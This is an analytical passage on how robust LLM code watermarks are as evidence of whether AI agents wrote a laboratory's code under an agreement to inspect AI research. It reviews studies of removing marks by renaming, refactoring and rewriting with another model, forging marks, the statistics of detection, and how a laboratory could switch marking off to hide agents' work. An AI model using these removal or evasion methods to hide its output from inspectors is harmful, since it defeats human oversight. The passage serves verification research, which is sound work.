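*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) was the first in-depth test of edits like this on Python. Suresh and colleagues had two of Meta's 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Code Llama, write HumanEval functions with one of two watermarks. One used ordinary green lists, and the other used the same green list at every position, which should make it more robust because changing one token can't affect the colour of the next. The functions averaged about 100 tokens, and fewer than 30% were detectable on their own, so they were tested in groups of three. A program then made five random edits, either all of one kind or a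 mixture. The detection rates below are averages over three runs.

| Edit | Green lists, Llama | Fixed list, Llama | Green lists, Code Llama | Fixed list, Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 82% | 72% |
| Renaming | 57% | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| Adding print statements | 58% | 32% | 61% | 26% |
| Adding error handling | 22% | 11% | 28% | 9% |
| Adding code that never runs | 38% | 1% | 45% | 3% |
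| Mixture | 34% | 14% | 35% | 12% |

False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 6%. Engineers have no reason to add code that never runs, but they often add debugging messages and error handling. With ordinary green lists, adding error handling alone reduced detection from 79% to 22% for Llama.

The fixed list turned out to be less robust than ordinary green lists. This may be because a name that is green once is green everywhere. A variable that appears eight times adds eight green tokens to the score, and one renaming can remove them all. With ordinary green lists, renaming removes fewer green tokens because the later appearances follow different tokens and are green only by chance. The very low rates after adding code that never runs may partly be bad luck. The program inserted nearly the same statement each time, so if its tokens happened to be red under the key, each copy would have lowered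 the score. Another key might have given a smaller drop.

Choi and colleagues found much less damage when they renamed variables in code marked with STONE. Detection fell from 42.8% to 39.5% after eight renamings, about as much as after their other edits. Detection was almost the same after four renamings as after eight, which suggests that many of these short functions had no more than four variables to rename. Suresh and colleagues also replaced names with random dictionary words. A long word can take several tokens, which would dilute the signal further.

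A watermark that uses variable naming styles survives more renaming in longer files. In files averaging about 40 lines, the detector recovered 98% of identifiers after four renamings and 2% after eight. In files averaging 463 lines, it recovered all of them even after 32, because the majority vote had many more variables to draw on. These edits changed a limited number of variables, whereas a project's style rules would affect all of them. Python programmers normally write variable names like `num_val`, and a reviewer or an automatic style checker that insisted on this would erase everything the naming styles carried.

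A newer method, *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains a neural network to hide four bits in a program's variable names and structure. The team measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one (0.5 for guessing). After half of the variables in 974 MBPP programs were renamed, RoCoMark's AUROC was still about 0.90, while SrcMarker's and RoSeMary's fell substantially further. In a similar test, Javidnia and colleagues found that their own method, SWaRL, held up much better than SWEET and green lists. Each team found its own method the most robust, but the results are plausible because both methods spread the mark beyond the choice of names.

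### Restructuring by hand

Moving a block of code to another file unchanged leaves most of a token-based watermark in place because only the first few tokens have new neighbours, although new indentation can do the damage described above. Mixing the block with other code is a bigger problem. Anthropic warns that its watermark may not be detectable in text mixed with other material, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The 200-token commit from earlier had 15 extra green tokens, for a z-score of 2.1. If the detector tested it as part of an otherwise unmarked 1,000-token file, z would fall to 15 / 15.8 ≈ 0.95. An inspector can avoid some of this dilution by testing only the lines that a commit adds, but not if an engineer has already mixed the agent's lines with their own.

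Changing how expressions are written affects few tokens, so STONE lost very little, but Choi and colleagues put part of their mark in these expressions. When they disrupted every sum and product whose order carried a bit, their detector recovered 42% of the identifiers in the smallest files and 82% in the largest. When they instead changed 10% of all the marked places at random, it recovered 10% in the smallest files and 94% in the largest. An earlier method, ACW, applies 45 standard refactorings to finished code, and its detector checks whether applying them again would change anything. In Choi and colleagues' tests, any single edit reduced ACW's detection rate to zero.

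Software made the edits in all of these tests. A programmer restructuring a module would combine several of these edits and make changes that no fixed list includes, such as splitting a function or replacing a list with a dictionary. No one yet knows how much of a watermark would survive that.

### Rewriting by another model

Engineers also have models rewrite whole files, for example to modernise old code or make it consistent with the rest of a project. If the rewriting model applies a watermark, the rewritten code carries it, so an agent that refactors its own earlier code may renew the mark. The studies below cover the less favourable case, in which the rewriting model adds no mark that the detector can use.

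Three studies tested this under different conditions. In all three, the rewriting model had the marked code but not the key, and it couldn't use the detector to check whether the mark was gone. Access to the detector would make removal considerably easier, so an inspector has good reason not to share it.

| | Choi and colleagues | Javidnia and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
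| Rewriting models | five, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1 | two small ones, with 3 and 7 billion parameters | five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Did rewrites have to work? | no test reported | no test reported | yes, they had to pass the tests |
| What counts as survival | detector recovers all 24 bits | marked code still scores higher | marked code still scores higher, or detector recovers all four bits |
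| Result expected by chance | one in 17 million | AUROC of 0.5 | AUROC of 0.5, or one in 16 |

Only Zhang and colleagues make sure the rewritten code is still usable. In the other studies, a rewrite that erased the mark by breaking the program could count against the watermark, even though nobody would want the result.

Choi and colleagues had each of their models rewrite 250 marked files. The detector recovered no identifiers after GPT-4.1 rewrote the files, one each after GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and four after Qwen3-Coder-30B. It recovered 82 after GPT-3.5-turbo, because that model often left some variable names or parts of the structure unchanged.

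Javidnia and colleagues' results look much better for watermarks. The table gives the AUROC before and after rewriting by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Method | HumanEval, before | After Qwen | After DeepSeek | MBPP, before | After Qwen | After DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 0.771 | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.890 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| SWEET | 0.798 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.898 | 0.787 | 0.747 |
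| SWaRL | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.684 | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.884 |

SWaRL lost the least in every test, but on HumanEval it still finished behind SWEET because it had started so far behind. However, the rewriting models were small and may have copied much of the original code, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. An AUROC of 0.7 is also less useful than it sounds, since STONE detected only 42.8% of watermarked code at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with an AUROC of 0.869.

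SWaRL may also seem robust because its detector was trained partly against human code. A high score after rewriting might mean that the first model's patterns remain, or only that the program looks machine-written. Running the detector on unmarked code rewritten by the same models would distinguish the two.

Zhang and colleagues used the most capable rewriting models and designed RoCoMark to withstand them. They trained it on rewritten programs to learn which features tend to survive. After rewriting, its average AUROC was 0.742 and it recovered 75% of individual bits, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged the mark more than GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. After rewriting by MiMo-V2.5-Pro, RoCoMark recovered the whole four-bit message from 46% of programs, compared with 41% for RoSeMary and 36% for SrcMarker. More thorough rewriting reduced message recovery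 with an early version of RoCoMark, from 57% after the lightest of four degrees of rewriting to 31% after the heaviest.

Four bits survive in 46% of programs while a 24-bit identifier almost never does, because recovering 24 bits exactly is much harder, even with error correction. A program that kept only a faint trace of the mark would count as a complete failure. RoCoMark can detect such traces, but that sensitivity also causes false positives. Its false-positive rate in the MiMo test was 4.6%, which would mean about 460 false accusations among the 9,900 innocent commits in the earlier example.

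### The argument that no watermark can survive

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand someone who is determined to remove it without lowering the quality of the output. They imagine a person who makes one small change after another, keeps those that leave the output just as good, and goes on until the result has nothing to do with the original wording. The person doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the method. The argument rests on four premises:

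1. The person can tell whether a changed output is still good.
2. A small change has a reasonable chance of keeping it good.
3. Enough small changes can lead from any good output to almost any other in a practical amount of time.
4. The detector rarely flags good outputs that have no connection with the key.

If these hold, the chance of detection after t changes is limited to

P(flagged) ≤ α + ε(t)

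Here α is the false-positive rate, and ε(t) measures how much the result still depends on the starting point. As t grows, ε shrinks towards zero. If α is 0.01% and ε has fallen to 1%, the detector flags the result at most 1.01% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so a cleverer design can avoid this limit only by making one of the premises false.

Checking quality is much easier for code than for prose. A person has to judge whether a rewritten essay is as good as the original, but a computer can run a program's tests in seconds. Zhang and colleagues ran tests on every rewrite in the RoCoMark study. However, tests can miss mistakes in cases they don't cover. The `//` bug in `mean_price` would pass every test in which the average is a whole number. In code that trains an AI model, a subtle mistake might show up only as a slightly worse model after a long and expensive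 run. A laboratory can therefore check most of its code easily, but perhaps not the training code, which an inspector cares about most.

Many small edits to code keep a program working the same way, such as changing names, substituting equivalent expressions or reordering independent lines. Watermarks that a provider adds to finished code depend on such edits, which someone else can usually undo without changing what the program does.

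The third premise is the most doubtful for large programs. A function like `mean_price` has only a few sensible versions, and a programmer can move between them in small steps. In a large module, many files may depend on one data structure, and replacing it piece by piece could break the tests at every stage until the last. Someone who accepted only working versions might never reach a different design, so a mark in the overall design could last longer than one in the names.

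A capable model can get around this by writing a new implementation all at once. Choi and colleagues separately prove a limit on marks added to finished code by changing only its form. If the new version depends only on what the old one did, and not on how it was written, the detector can recover the mark only by chance. Their results with GPT-4.1 came close to this, but those with GPT-3.5-turbo did not, because it reused parts of the code it was given.

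An inspector can't give up the fourth premise, that false positives are rare. A detector that flagged a large share of ordinary programs would still flag many programs after any amount of rewriting, but its results would be useless as evidence.

The argument therefore applies well to short, well-tested functions and less certainly to large systems. It also leaves largely open how much effort rewriting takes. A model can rewrite one function in a few seconds, but a laboratory that wanted to hide its agents' work would have to rewrite thousands of commits, test each one and accept some new bugs, although better agents would make this easier.

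### Marks that are harder to remove

One response is to put the mark where it is harder to remove. Suresh and colleagues suggested marking a program's syntax tree instead of its tokens, and several later methods do something similar. A mark in the tree survives reformatting, but the results with GPT-4.1 show that it can still disappear completely when a model rewrites the code.

RoCoMark aims to hide its mark in features of the program's logic that a rewriting model is likely to keep. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds up the even numbers at even positions in a list. SrcMarker, RoSeMary and RoCoMark each hid the message 0011 in it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote all three versions. Afterwards, RoCoMark's detector still read 0011, while SrcMarker's read 1011 and RoSeMary's read 0101. The rewriting model had changed most of the names in RoCoMark's version but kept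 the `while` loop that RoCoMark had substituted for the original `for` loop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loop's structure helped the mark survive.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also turned the `for` loops in the other two versions into `while` loops. The original `while` loop may have survived because this model tends to write them in such rewrites anyway. If so, unmarked code would acquire the same feature, making it poor evidence of a watermark. Any watermark trained to match what rewriting models leave unchanged could have the same problem.

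A provider could also put the mark in the program's behaviour. If nobody has specified what `mean_price` should do with an empty list, the model could write it to return zero, return `None` or raise an error, and the key could determine which. A rewrite that preserved the function's behaviour exactly would keep the mark. Choi and colleagues' proof wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the mark doesn't affect behaviour. Changing the choice could break other code that relied on it.

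This would make the mark harder to remove only where other code relies on the choice, because elsewhere anyone can change it without breaking other code. But where other code relies on it, the choice may matter too much to let the watermarking key decide it. A short function also has few such choices, so a detector would need to combine evidence from many functions. None of the studies above tested a mark of this kind.

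## What a detected or missing watermark shows about authorship

If a watermark survives until someone commits the code, the inspector has a score for each function or file and must infer from it who wrote the code. The inspector can draw the wrong conclusion even with an accurate detector, because the meaning of a flag depends on how much watermarked code the repository contains and how that code got there.

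### A repository of 10,000 functions

If 500 of a repository's 10,000 functions came from models with the watermark switched on, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 unmarked functions. The table compares a detection rate of 80% with one of 20%, which is more realistic for short pieces of code.

| | 80% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Marked functions flagged | 400 | 100 |
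| Unmarked functions flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 51% |
| Marked functions missed | 100 | 400 |
| Share of unflagged functions that have a mark | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Before any test, a randomly chosen function has a 5% chance of carrying a watermark. If the weaker detector flags it, that chance rises to 51%, which is a good reason to check the function's history but a poor basis for an accusation. If the detector doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to 4.1%, so the inspector learns almost nothing.

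The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate / false-positive rate

Here the odds that a function is watermarked are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19, before the test. A flag from the stronger detector multiplies those odds by 80, and a flag from the weaker one multiplies them by 20. If the laboratory had mostly kept its promise and only 50 functions were watermarked, the stronger detector would flag 40 of them and about 100 unmarked functions, so most of its flags would be wrong.

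An inspector won't know in advance how many functions are marked but can estimate the number from the total number of flags. With 80% detection, there are 495 flags. Subtracting the 100 flags expected if all 10,000 functions were unmarked, then dividing by the difference between the detection and false-positive rates (0.79), gives an estimate of 500 marked functions. The weaker detector leads to the same estimate, but with a standard error of about 70 functions instead of 17. This could be enough to enforce a cap on the share of code that models write, even though the inspector couldn't say which functions they wrote. However, the inspector would need to know the detection rate for that laboratory's code, and a benchmark of short Python problems is a poor guide to it.

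### Stricter thresholds and pooled tests

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about one false flag. If the scores follow a normal curve, the stronger detector would still find 29% of the marked functions at that rate, or about 145, while the weaker one would find about six.

Pooling the scores of functions in the same file can make the weaker detector useful if the marked code is concentrated in a few files. Suppose the repository has 1,000 files of ten functions each, and models wrote everything in 50 of them. Combining a marked file's ten scores raises the average result from 1.5 standard deviations above chance to 4.7. At a false-positive rate of 0.01% per file, the detector would flag about 42 of the 50 marked files and probably flag no unmarked files. But if the 500 marked functions were spread over 500 files, one in each, the same test would probably flag none of them.

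Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design*, give a similar calculation for RoSeMary's four-bit marks. One function yields z = 1.92 on average, and five together yield 4.29. If every bit in unmarked code were an independent coin toss, at least 19 of the 20 bits from five functions would match about once in 50,000 times.

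That assumption is doubtful for code, because an engineer who writes loops and names variables the same way in all five functions could produce the same four bits each time. The chance of a false match would then be closer to one in 16.

Repeated text causes even larger errors. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an unmarked text of 256 tokens with a bullet list that repeated the same few layout tokens. A green-list detector gave the text a score that it calculated would occur by chance once in 10²¹ times. Scoring repeats only once, as Meta's detector does, fixes this. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025), 15–20% of the data was repeated, and removing the repeats left detection about as good as before.

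For a pooled test, the detector has to remove repeats across the whole pool, not just within each file, because repositories are full of copied licence notices, import lines and helper functions. Suppose an unmarked licence notice scores one standard deviation above chance. About one unmarked text in six scores at least that high. If 100 files contain the notice and the detector treats the copies as independent, their combined score is 10 standard deviations above chance, which would wrongly look like overwhelming evidence that a model wrote the licence.

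### Real marks that point to the wrong author

Even if detection made no statistical errors, a mark would show only where some of the tokens came from. Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, and that a match gives no information about ownership or authorship. Its help page is more cautious, describing a detected mark as a sign that Claude "may have" generated or processed the content.

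If an engineer pastes a chatbot's sorting routine into a file, a detector that flags the routine as model-written is correct, but a person decided that it was needed and where it should go. If the routine is pasted into a much longer function, the watermark covers only the pasted lines.

An engineer might design a new training method, write a detailed specification and have an agent turn it into 2,000 lines of code. The code may have a strong watermark even though a human did the research. In the opposite case, an agent runs experiments overnight and describes its best idea in a short note, and an engineer types the code by hand. The repository then has no watermark, although this case is much closer to what a ban on automated research would forbid.

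The effect of reformatting is harder to predict. United Nations University points out that if Claude regenerates a document to tidy it, the output can carry the mark, whereas a separate formatting tool adds no model-written text to mark. For code, the amount of choice the model had matters more. When a model copies a human-written function with different indentation, it generates every token, but nearly all of them are certain, so the watermark can influence very few of them. If the engineer also asks it to choose clearer names and add comments, those choices can carry a mark. A long file might then test positive because of its comments, even though a human wrote every line that runs.

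Copied libraries could become the most common problem. Anthropic applies its marks worldwide, so open-source projects will contain more and more marked code. A laboratory that copies such a project into its repository copies the marks too. An inspector can exclude many of these cases by comparing flagged files with public code. This works less well when an engineer has copied only a few functions and adapted them.

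Watermarked training data leaves traces in a model, which *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls radioactivity. These traces could also mislead an inspector. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write watermarked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 of them. They showed the smaller model those solutions again and recorded which token it ranked most likely at each step. Its predictions matched the watermark key's preferences so consistently that the result would occur by chance less than once in 10⁸³ times, even with the basic version of the test.

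The researchers had up to about two million tokens to work with, so the trace in any short passage was faint. If it were spread evenly, it would raise the score of a 200-token function by only about 0.2 standard deviations, far too little to flag it. Pooling makes a false attribution more likely, because 100,000 tokens with the same trace would pass z = 4. The trace would probably be weaker in new code than in the solutions the model had trained on. Still, if a laboratory trained its own model on Claude's output, its repository could test positive for Claude's key when tested as a whole, even if Claude wrote none of it.

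An agent that copies a passage from a marked file also copies the mark, even if its model was never trained on marked code. The radioactivity studies exclude token sequences that the model could have copied from its input, but an inspector who has only the finished code can't identify those sequences.

### What a missing mark leaves open

A negative result can mean that a person wrote the code, but there are many other possible explanations. Besides editing and short length, Anthropic lists models that predate its marking and products that don't support it. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it also lists unusual sampling settings. These include temperature, which programmers often lower when they want predictable code. The EU code of practice doesn't require a watermark in text under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University, and many commits are shorter than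 that.

A missing watermark is informative only if the inspector knows that a marked version would probably have been detected. If a new module of several thousand tokens is suspected of coming from a model known to apply the watermark, a very low score would be fair evidence that the model didn't write it or that someone rewrote it thoroughly. A five-token bug fix is too short for its score to be evidence either way.

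### Files with more than one author

Most files in an active repository will mix human and model code, which dilutes the watermark. Localized detection addresses this by searching the file for watermarked sections.

TextSeal's detector scores windows of increasing size. It starts with windows of 50 tokens, each overlapping half of the previous one, then doubles the size to 100, 200 and so on. A file of 12,000 tokens has about 960 windows in all. The detector picks out the highest-scoring windows and calculates how often unmarked text would score as high.

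Searching this many windows creates many chances for a false alarm, so the detector has to correct for them. Suppose the best window has a score that unmarked text would reach once in 100 million times. With 960 windows, the chance that at least one would reach that score is up to 960 times greater. TextSeal also tests the file as a whole and looks for combinations of several windows. It takes the best of the three results, so it corrects by another factor of three. The corrected chance of a false alarm is about one in 35,000, which is still strong evidence of a watermark.

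Sander and colleagues tested this by placing a marked answer of 400 tokens in unmarked Wikipedia articles. An ordinary test of the whole document stopped working at around 4,000 tokens, even with a lenient threshold of 1%. The localized test still found the answer in a 12,000-token document, with a result that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. It also worked when they split the answer into two or three pieces within an 8,000-token document, but it was much less reliable with five pieces of 80 tokens each.

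The same search would need far more code. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000, corrected for 2,880 tests (960 × 3), requires a z-score of about 5.4. With green lists and a fifth of the tokens free, as in the earlier examples, a marked block would have to be about 1,300 tokens long to reach that score. If the detector could ignore the fixed tokens perfectly, a block of about 260 tokens would be enough. TextSeal gives more weight to tokens with higher entropy, which should bring the required length closer to 260.

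Localized detection could find a module that an agent wrote inside a large file, but probably not a dozen lines that the agent changed in someone else's function.

### Marks that name a model or a deployment

Detecting an ordinary watermark shows that the code matches one key. An inspector might want to know more, such as which version of a model wrote the code, or whether it came from an autonomous agent or from a tool that completes an engineer's lines. A provider could give each of these deployments its own key or put an identifier in a multi-bit watermark. Anthropic says its current watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

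Separate keys make false positives more common, just as a large set of possible messages does. With 100 keys and a false-positive rate of 0.01% for each, about 1% of unmarked functions would match at least one key, and the repository would again have about 95 false flags. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) analyses this effect and proposes reserving some tokens for a common mark that shows only whether the text has a watermark. The detector looks for an identity only if it finds the common mark.

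A similar problem arises if the inspector doesn't know which model's tokenizer to use. *ByteMark* (2026) finds that detection falls to near chance with the wrong tokenizer, and trying several requires the same kind of correction as trying several keys.

Multi-bit marks can also identify the wrong model. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put 24 bits in 300 tokens of prose, enough for a user number, a time and a model, and recovered 92% of the bits. If the errors were independent, all 24 bits would be right only about 14% of the time, and one wrong bit could point to a different user or model.

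Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *CertMark*, address this with a detector that gives no name when the evidence is too thin. Their method uses the message as well as the key to compute the random numbers in Aaronson's scheme. The detector tries every possible message, and a wrong one scores no better than chance. For a message of k bits, the probability of returning a wrong one is at most:

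(2ᵏ − 1) × the probability that chance alone would give the winning score or higher

An 8-bit message has 255 wrong alternatives. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the winning score, the chance that at least one does is at most about 0.26%. The inspector sets a maximum acceptable risk, and the detector returns no answer when this limit exceeds it.

With the maximum set at 1%, the detector declined for 8% of message parts when a small Qwen model freely continued a text, but for 73% when the model summarised news articles. Batorski and colleagues didn't test code, but the articles limited the model's choice of words much as a programming language and an existing project limit an agent's. When the detector could run the original model to calculate how likely each token had been, it declined for 39% of the summary parts instead of 73%.

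A watermark that identifies autonomous agents would be more useful for enforcing a ban on automated research than one that identifies only "Claude". But it would still record only the identifier that the laboratory configured its software to write. If the laboratory ran an agent under the identifier of a line-completion tool, the agent's code would look as if an engineer had written it with that tool's help.

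### Forged marks and the accused

People can forge watermarks, so code that a model never wrote can test positive. A score that would occur by chance only once in a million times makes coincidence very unlikely, but it does not rule out forgery. A rival state or a disgruntled employee might forge a watermark to make a laboratory look guilty. A guilty laboratory could also claim that a genuine watermark was forged.

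An inspectorate could still use a detection to decide where to look next. If a flagged commit matches an agent's session log from the same hour, the case that the agent wrote the code is much stronger, because a forger would have to fake both the watermark and the log. If the logs show an engineer typing the code over several days, the inspectorate may instead need to explain why the watermark is there. Batorski and colleagues likewise warn against treating a watermark alone as conclusive when the stakes are high.

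Cryptographers are working on watermarks that resist forgery. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a scheme that uses one key to create marks and another to verify them. Its definition of forgery depends on how close a text is to genuine output and how long the copied passage must be. The scheme would stop someone from forging the mark on new text, but anyone could still copy real marked code into a repository to incriminate the repository's owner.

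### Who should run the detector

The choice of who holds the key affects how easily someone could forge a mark and whose word the other side has to take.

If the provider runs the detector, the key stays secret, but everyone else has to trust the provider's answers. That would be a serious weakness in an inspection, where the provider may be the laboratory under suspicion. A zero-knowledge proof might solve this problem, because it lets one side convince another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing secret inputs such as the key.

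RoSeMary lets a watermark's owner prove that it was detected in disputed code without revealing their secret signature. An inspector uses a public model to convert the code into a list of numbers, which the owner confirms. The owner then proves that a fixed decoder turns those numbers into a signature close enough to the secret one. Producing the proof takes about seven seconds, and anyone can check it in about 0.12 seconds.

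RoSeMary's proof guarantees that a match was calculated correctly, but the match can still be false, because RoSeMary wrongly matches 5–7% of unmarked functions. The proof also doesn't tie the owner to a signature chosen before the dispute. An owner who knows the decoder could therefore work out which signature the code happens to contain and then prove a match with that. Requiring owners to register a sealed copy of their signature in advance would fix this.

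Zhang and colleagues designed the system for companies that want to claim code as their own. A laboratory under inspection would want to show that code is not its own, but the system cannot prove that a mark is absent. PVMark, which *DHMark* (2026) describes, is closer to what an inspector needs because it lets outsiders check that someone ran a secret-key detector correctly, whether or not it found a mark. But the proof would cover only the key that the laboratory registered, which may not be the key its agents used.

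An inspectorate that holds the key doesn't need to trust the laboratory's answers. Inspectors could test any file without warning and rerun a disputed test. But in most of the methods described so far, the same key creates and detects the mark, so whoever holds it can also produce marked code. A laboratory accused by inspectors from a rival country would object that they could have marked the code themselves. Keeping the key in a sealed machine that both sides have examined, and that returns only scores, would reduce this risk. The machine should also log every query, since testing slightly different versions of a file repeatedly could help someone remove a mark.

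The remaining option is to let anyone run the detector. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) notes that people would no longer have to trust the provider not to certify false positives, but warns that publishing the detector would make the watermark easier to break and imitate.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier public access to a detector makes it to forge or remove watermarks in prose, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Forgery succeeded on up to 79% of texts, depending on the watermark, when the detector revealed a score for every token, but almost never when it returned only yes or no. Public access mattered less for removal, because paraphrasing without any detector already removed 70–95% of watermarks. A yes-or-no detector raised this to 81–99%.

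One proposed compromise builds on TextSeal, which picks one of two keys at random for each token. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private. In genuine output, the two keys should give about the same score. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a watermark raises only the public score, so a test with the private key can reveal the difference. The provider could license the full detector to regulators or investigators, such as an inspectorate.

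The private test caught most forgeries by people who didn't know about it, but up to 45% went undetected when the forger knew about the test and could see every token's public score. Milis and colleagues therefore describe the remaining risk as real but bounded. Limiting the public detector to yes-or-no answers would reduce that risk.

Splitting the key also makes the watermark harder to detect, which matters more for code than for prose. Each key affects only half of the tokens, so the public detector gets about half the z-score that a single key would give and needs four times as much code to reach the same threshold. The full detector uses both halves but includes the random variation from both keys, so it needs about twice as much code. A 200-token commit that reached z = 4.7 with one key would score about 3.3 on the full detector and 2.4 on the public one.

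## Why a party that runs its own models could switch the watermark off

A detector can find a watermark only if someone switched the watermark on. Google and Anthropic do this openly, but a laboratory that was secretly breaking an agreement on AI research would want the opposite. The objection to relying on watermarks in an inspection has four premises:

1. Whoever runs a model controls sampling, the step that picks each token, and this is where the watermark goes in.
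2. The laboratory runs its own models.
3. A laboratory doing forbidden work has a reason to hide it.
4. The inspector can't see how the laboratory had set up sampling when an agent wrote the code.

If all four are true, the inspector can infer almost nothing about who wrote an unmarked commit. The watermark would then be least informative about the agents that the laboratory most wants to hide.

The usual watermarking methods, such as green lists, Aaronson's method, SynthID-Text's tournament and textGrain, change how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. They don't change the neural network itself, so the watermark depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) starts from this weakness.

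Outsiders already have no way to check how a commercial chatbot's watermark is configured, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out. A provider has good reason to leave very predictable text unmarked, and code is often predictable. No provider discloses whether it does this, below what entropy threshold, or for how much of its output.

An inspector can't tell from short pieces of code whether the watermark is on, either. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on 364 programming problems with two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Watermarked programs got a higher detection score than unmarked ones only 55–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

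### What a missing mark is worth

The value of a missing mark depends on how likely it is that the laboratory left the watermark on. Call that chance q, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate α. An agent's code escapes a flag if the watermark was on and the detector missed it, or if the watermark was off and the detector made no false accusation:

P(no flag | agent) = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − α)

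For code that a person wrote, the probability is 1 − α. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a missing mark should change the inspector's mind. A ratio of 1 means the missing mark shouldn't change it at all.

With d = 80%, α = 1% and the watermark certainly on, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.99 ≈ 0.20. A missing mark is then about a fifth as likely for an agent's code as for a person's, so it is useful evidence that a person wrote the code. If there is only a 5% chance that the laboratory left the watermark on, the ratio rises to 0.96.

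The table also gives results for an inspector who initially thinks an agent is as likely as a person to have written the code.

| Chance the watermark was on | Ratio, 80% detection | Chance an agent wrote it | Ratio, 20% detection | Chance an agent wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.81 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 38% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% | 0.96 | 49% |
| 5% | 0.96 | 49% | 0.99 | 50% |

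Testing more code doesn't help much, because a laboratory that turned the watermark off for one commit in a project probably turned it off for all of them. In that case the ratio for the whole set can't fall below 1 − q, or 0.95, however many commits the inspector tests. Suppose the detector flags none of 100 commits from the same project. An inspector who mistakenly treated them as independent would raise 0.96 to the 100th power, get 0.017, and conclude that people almost certainly wrote them.

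A flag is much better evidence than the lack of one, and it can help incriminate a laboratory even if the watermark was probably off. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the stronger detector in the earlier example still found 29% of marked functions. If there was only a 5% chance that the watermark was on, a function written by an agent would be about 146 times as likely to be flagged as one written by a person. The inspector would see few flags, though, because only about 1.5% of the agent's functions would get one, so finding none would do little to clear the laboratory.

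The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has data on how a state would behave under such an agreement. The practical question is whether anything could raise q towards 100%.

### Building the mark into the weights

One answer is to move the watermark from the sampling step into the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Ordinary sampling from such a model produces marked text.

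Christ and colleagues watermark a model by adding a small random amount to the raw score of every token in its vocabulary. They draw these amounts once from a normal distribution, and the list of amounts is the key. The model then writes tokens with positive amounts slightly more often, whatever the context. The detector adds up the amounts for the tokens in a text, counting each different token once. With a strong enough watermark, it found at least 80% of responses of about 300 tokens, at a false-positive rate of no more than 5%. The responses included stories, essays and code from two small models.

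They also prove that the mark is "unremovable" in a limited sense. Suppose someone has the marked model but not the original, and their best guess about the original is the marked version plus or minus random noise. To remove the mark, that person has to change the scores by nearly √n times as much as the watermark did, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000, √n is about 224. The proof leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so this is only a rough guide, but a change anywhere near that size would ruin the model's writing.

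A laboratory under inspection doesn't fit this description, because it trained the model and can keep the original. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark can withstand someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model.

Later methods are easier to detect, even in code. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change the last layer of the network so that the favoured tokens depend on the context, as they do with ordinary green lists. Their detector compares the probabilities that the marked and original models give to each of the T tokens in a text:

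score = (1/T) Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, continued existing Python files for 200 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 92% of the watermarked passages from Llama 2 and 84% of those from Mistral. The usual green-list method found 49% and 41%, and the method of Christ and colleagues found 72% and 60%.

These rates are high for code, but the task was easier than an agent's. The models sampled at a temperature of 1 and had no tests to pass, and the researchers measured how natural the code looked rather than whether it ran. Bakshi and colleagues also warn that the typical score of unmarked text depends on its source. A threshold that works for one set of human-written files may produce more false positives on another laboratory's code or a different model's output.

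Marks in a model's weights also tend to fade when someone trains the model further. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put several such marks into Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned all the model's weights on ordinary web text. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%. "Distilled" means the researchers trained the model to imitate a watermarked one. GaussMark adds random noise to part of the network.

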